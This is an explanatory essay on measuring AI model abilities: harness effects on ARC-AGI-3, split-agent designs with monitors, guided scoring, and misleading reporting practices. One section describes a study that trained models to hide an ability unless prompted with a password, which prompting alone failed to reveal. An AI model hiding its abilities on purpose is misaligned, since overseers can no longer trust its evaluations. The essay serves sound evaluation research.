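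The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests models on games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and must work out the rules and the goal. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while leading models scored below 1% in March 2026.

The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard originally excluded custom harnesses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the ARC Prize Foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a system for a particular task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had a hand-made harness for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the harness evidently supplied much of the solution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a custom system called Tycho with 100% on the public games.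 Developers can study those games before they build anything, though, so the private games are the better test.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) points out that a plain harness can also distort a score. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness, and 38.3% when the software kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. Neither setting contains anything about the games, so this gain can't come from supplied information. However, OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting, and it benefits from a higher score.

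ARC Prize has since run both kinds of harness itself, on games it keeps off the public web. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, which compare the number of actions a model needs with the number a typical person needs:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
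| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. This keeps conditions equal for all developers, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. But someone who saw only the 62.7% score would conclude that GPT-6 Astra still struggles to learn new games, even though it struggled mostly when it lacked its memory.

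ARC Prize's testing policy is now to publish results from both harnesses under separate labels. The policy also specifies a single run, so the gaps of a point or two in the last column may be due to chance, but the gaps between the columns are far too large to be.

A buyer should look for scores from the harness closest to the product they will use. A score that relies on a memory feature that comes with the product can still count as unprompted.

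### Keeping everything fixed except the ability

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments in AI research. A model that chooses well could still score badly if its code didn't work, so *TasteVal* uses a fixed harness to separate choosing experiments from coding them. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run and directs none of the research.

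The Coder could still leak ideas, so two monitoring models read the messages between the agents. One rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other sends back reports that suggest a next step or reveal scores on the final test. In a trial, the first monitor's decisions matched the labels from Jaffe and Sherburn on all 30 descriptions. This is a good result, but with only 30 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

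Twenty-four human experts worked through the same Coder with the same budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. The multiplier is a ratio of computing time, so a model that needs 20 hours to reach a score the best expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 over the tasks it attempted, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

A fixed harness can put a model at a disadvantage, as the standard one did to GPT-6 Astra. Jaffe and Sherburn checked for this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.84 with the jobs split and 0.80 when it did both. This is reassuring, but the interval for the ratio of the two multipliers is 0.69 to 1.67, which leaves room for a sizeable effect. In the split setup, the Coder was also a copy of Opus 4.8, so the check doesn't show whether a model from another company would lose more by having to work through Opus 4.8.

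To test how much the models depended on knowing the scoring rule, the researchers withheld it and the running scores on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The lower figures also aren't a fair comparison with people, because the experts had worked with the rule. Still, real research seldom comes with a clean scoring rule, so we can't assume the 2.3 figure applies to it.

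Jaffe and Sherburn did little to tune the harness or the prompts, so their result applies only to models in this set-up. A safety evaluator should expect that more elicitation could raise the score.

### Scores with and without guidance

A benchmark can also report how a model does at two levels of help. In Cybench, an early example from 2024 made up of hacking exercises, an agent received either just the goal or a series of smaller questions that led it through the steps of a solution.

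*CodeTaste* (2026) applies the idea to refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what the program does. It checks whether an agent makes the same structural changes that human developers made in 100 large refactorings from real projects. Agents do reasonably well with detailed instructions, but much worse when told only which part of the code to improve. Without the detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 7.9%, and having it plan before editing raised the score to 15.1%.

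The planning step gave the model no information about the code, so that gain points to an ability it wasn't fully using. The low unguided scores are harder to interpret. A program can usually be reorganised in more than one sensible way, and an agent gets no credit for choosing a good one that the developers didn't. Part of the gap between the guided and unguided scores may just be due to the unguided agent not knowing which solution the developers chose.

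### How a report can mislead

The most common fault is probably choosing a prompt by its score on the test questions. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 questions, and every prompt has a true success rate of 60%. If chance affects each score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 73%. Reporting that score would overstate the prompt's success rate by about 13 points, because the same prompt would score about 60% on new questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

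Separate test questions remove that bias, but a report that shows only the best prompt can still mislead. If one wording scores 88% and eleven similar ones score about 55%, a user who phrases the instruction their own way will probably get about 55%. The tester should list every prompt they tried, with its score. Publishing a plan in advance makes it harder to leave any out, and Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a procedure for this in *PREP-Eval*.

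The software that scores the answers can also misread them. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that multiple-choice answers are easy to score automatically. Free-text answers are harder because a reply can open with one answer and end with another, as one of Jo's did, and the software may read the wrong one.

Such errors are worst when they affect one condition more than another, which is likely here because a self-checking prompt changes the format of the reply. For example, a model might be right 70% of the time with or without the prompt. If the software can't find an answer in 20% of the replies without the prompt and 2% of those with it, and marks those replies wrong, the measured score rises from 56% to 69% even though the model has not improved. Using another model as the grader doesn't remove the problem,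 especially if the grader's prompt includes a constraint that no longer applies. In either case, someone should read a sample of replies from each condition and compare their own marks with the automated ones.

The rule for combining repeated runs also matters. For example, suppose two models answer every question ten times. Model A is right 93% of the time on each question, while Model B is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

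| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 93% | 50% |
| Right at least once in ten | nearly 100% | 50% |
| Right all ten times | 48% | 50% |

Under the strictest rule, which requires ten correct answers in a row, B scores higher than A, although A can answer every question and B only half of them. The rule measures consistency as well as reasoning ability. That may suit a company that can't tolerate a single error, but it is a bad way to find out what a model can work out. The average is the safest figure to report first, and the tester can add the others where a reader needs them.

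### When no prompt works

A model that fails under every prompt tried may still have the ability. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from a team at AISI, makes the general point that you can't tell from a pass rate alone whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested this with models whose abilities the researchers knew. They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered the ability on a programming task from the models that hid it best. Someone who tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that these models couldn't write the programs.

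These models were built to resist prompting, whereas a model that overlooks an expired licence probably isn't hiding anything. But the experiment still shows that a model can have the ability even when a long list of prompts fails to elicit it.

One difficulty with training is that enough examples will teach a model something new. To limit this, the tester can use few examples and take them from a different kind of constraint. If a model starts to account for expired licences after 20 examples about cars and pianos that have to be in a particular place, it had very likely learned about licences already. If it needs 10,000 examples about expired documents, the training may have taught it the rule.

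### Which runs support which claim

| Claim | Runs it needs | Controls it needs | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does it unprompted | Plain questions with the system prompt and harness that users get, several runs each | The same questions without the constraint, and a sample of ordinary requests | The claim is false for questions like these |
| The model does it when told to check | The same questions with one instruction, chosen on other questions | Both halves of each pair, matched control text, and a baseline with equal information and computation | This instruction doesn't work, but another might |
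| The model can be made to do it | Many prompts, tools, larger token budgets and some further training, then one final test on new questions | A record of all the help given, the score that guessing would get with as many attempts, and questions that the help doesn't cover | Weak evidence that the ability is missing, and stronger the more methods the tester tried |

To judge a report, a reader can find the row of the table that matches its runs and check whether the report's headline claim belongs to a row further down. If a model could get the right answers through caution alone, the last row also requires paired questions.

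### One result, written up twice

Here is an invented report on the licence questions:

> Our assistant reasons reliably about hidden constraints. With self-checking switched on, its accuracy rises from 52% to 94%.

And here is a proper report of the same experiment:

> We tested whether the assistant takes account of conditions that a question doesn't spell out, using 100 pairs of everyday questions. One version of each pair has such a condition, and a small edit removes it from the other. We ran every question five times with the product's normal system prompt, and all figures are averages over runs. We chose the checking instruction, "Check that the plan is possible", from 12 candidates (listed in the appendix) on 40 other pairs, where they scored between 55% and 94% on questions with a condition. Compared with the control instruction, "Read the question with care", it improved the difference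 by 10 points (95% interval 3 to 17), and replies to the two were about equally long. We read 200 replies by hand, and the software had misread one. Without the checking instruction, the assistant misses about half of these conditions. With it, the assistant misses fewer but gives needlessly careful advice more than three times as often. If one question in 20 had a hidden condition and the rest resembled our edited versions, the instruction would lower overall accuracy from 89% to 70%, so we don't recommend switching it on for everyone. We tried no further training, so these results don't show the most that the model could do.
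>
> | | Careful answer, condition present | Careful answer, condition absent | Difference |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Plain question | 52% | 9% | 43 points |
> | "Read the question with care" | 58% | 11% | 47 points |
> | "Check that the plan is possible" | 88% | 31% | 57 points |

The 94% in the short version is the winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose that prompt, and it excludes every question where caution was a mistake.
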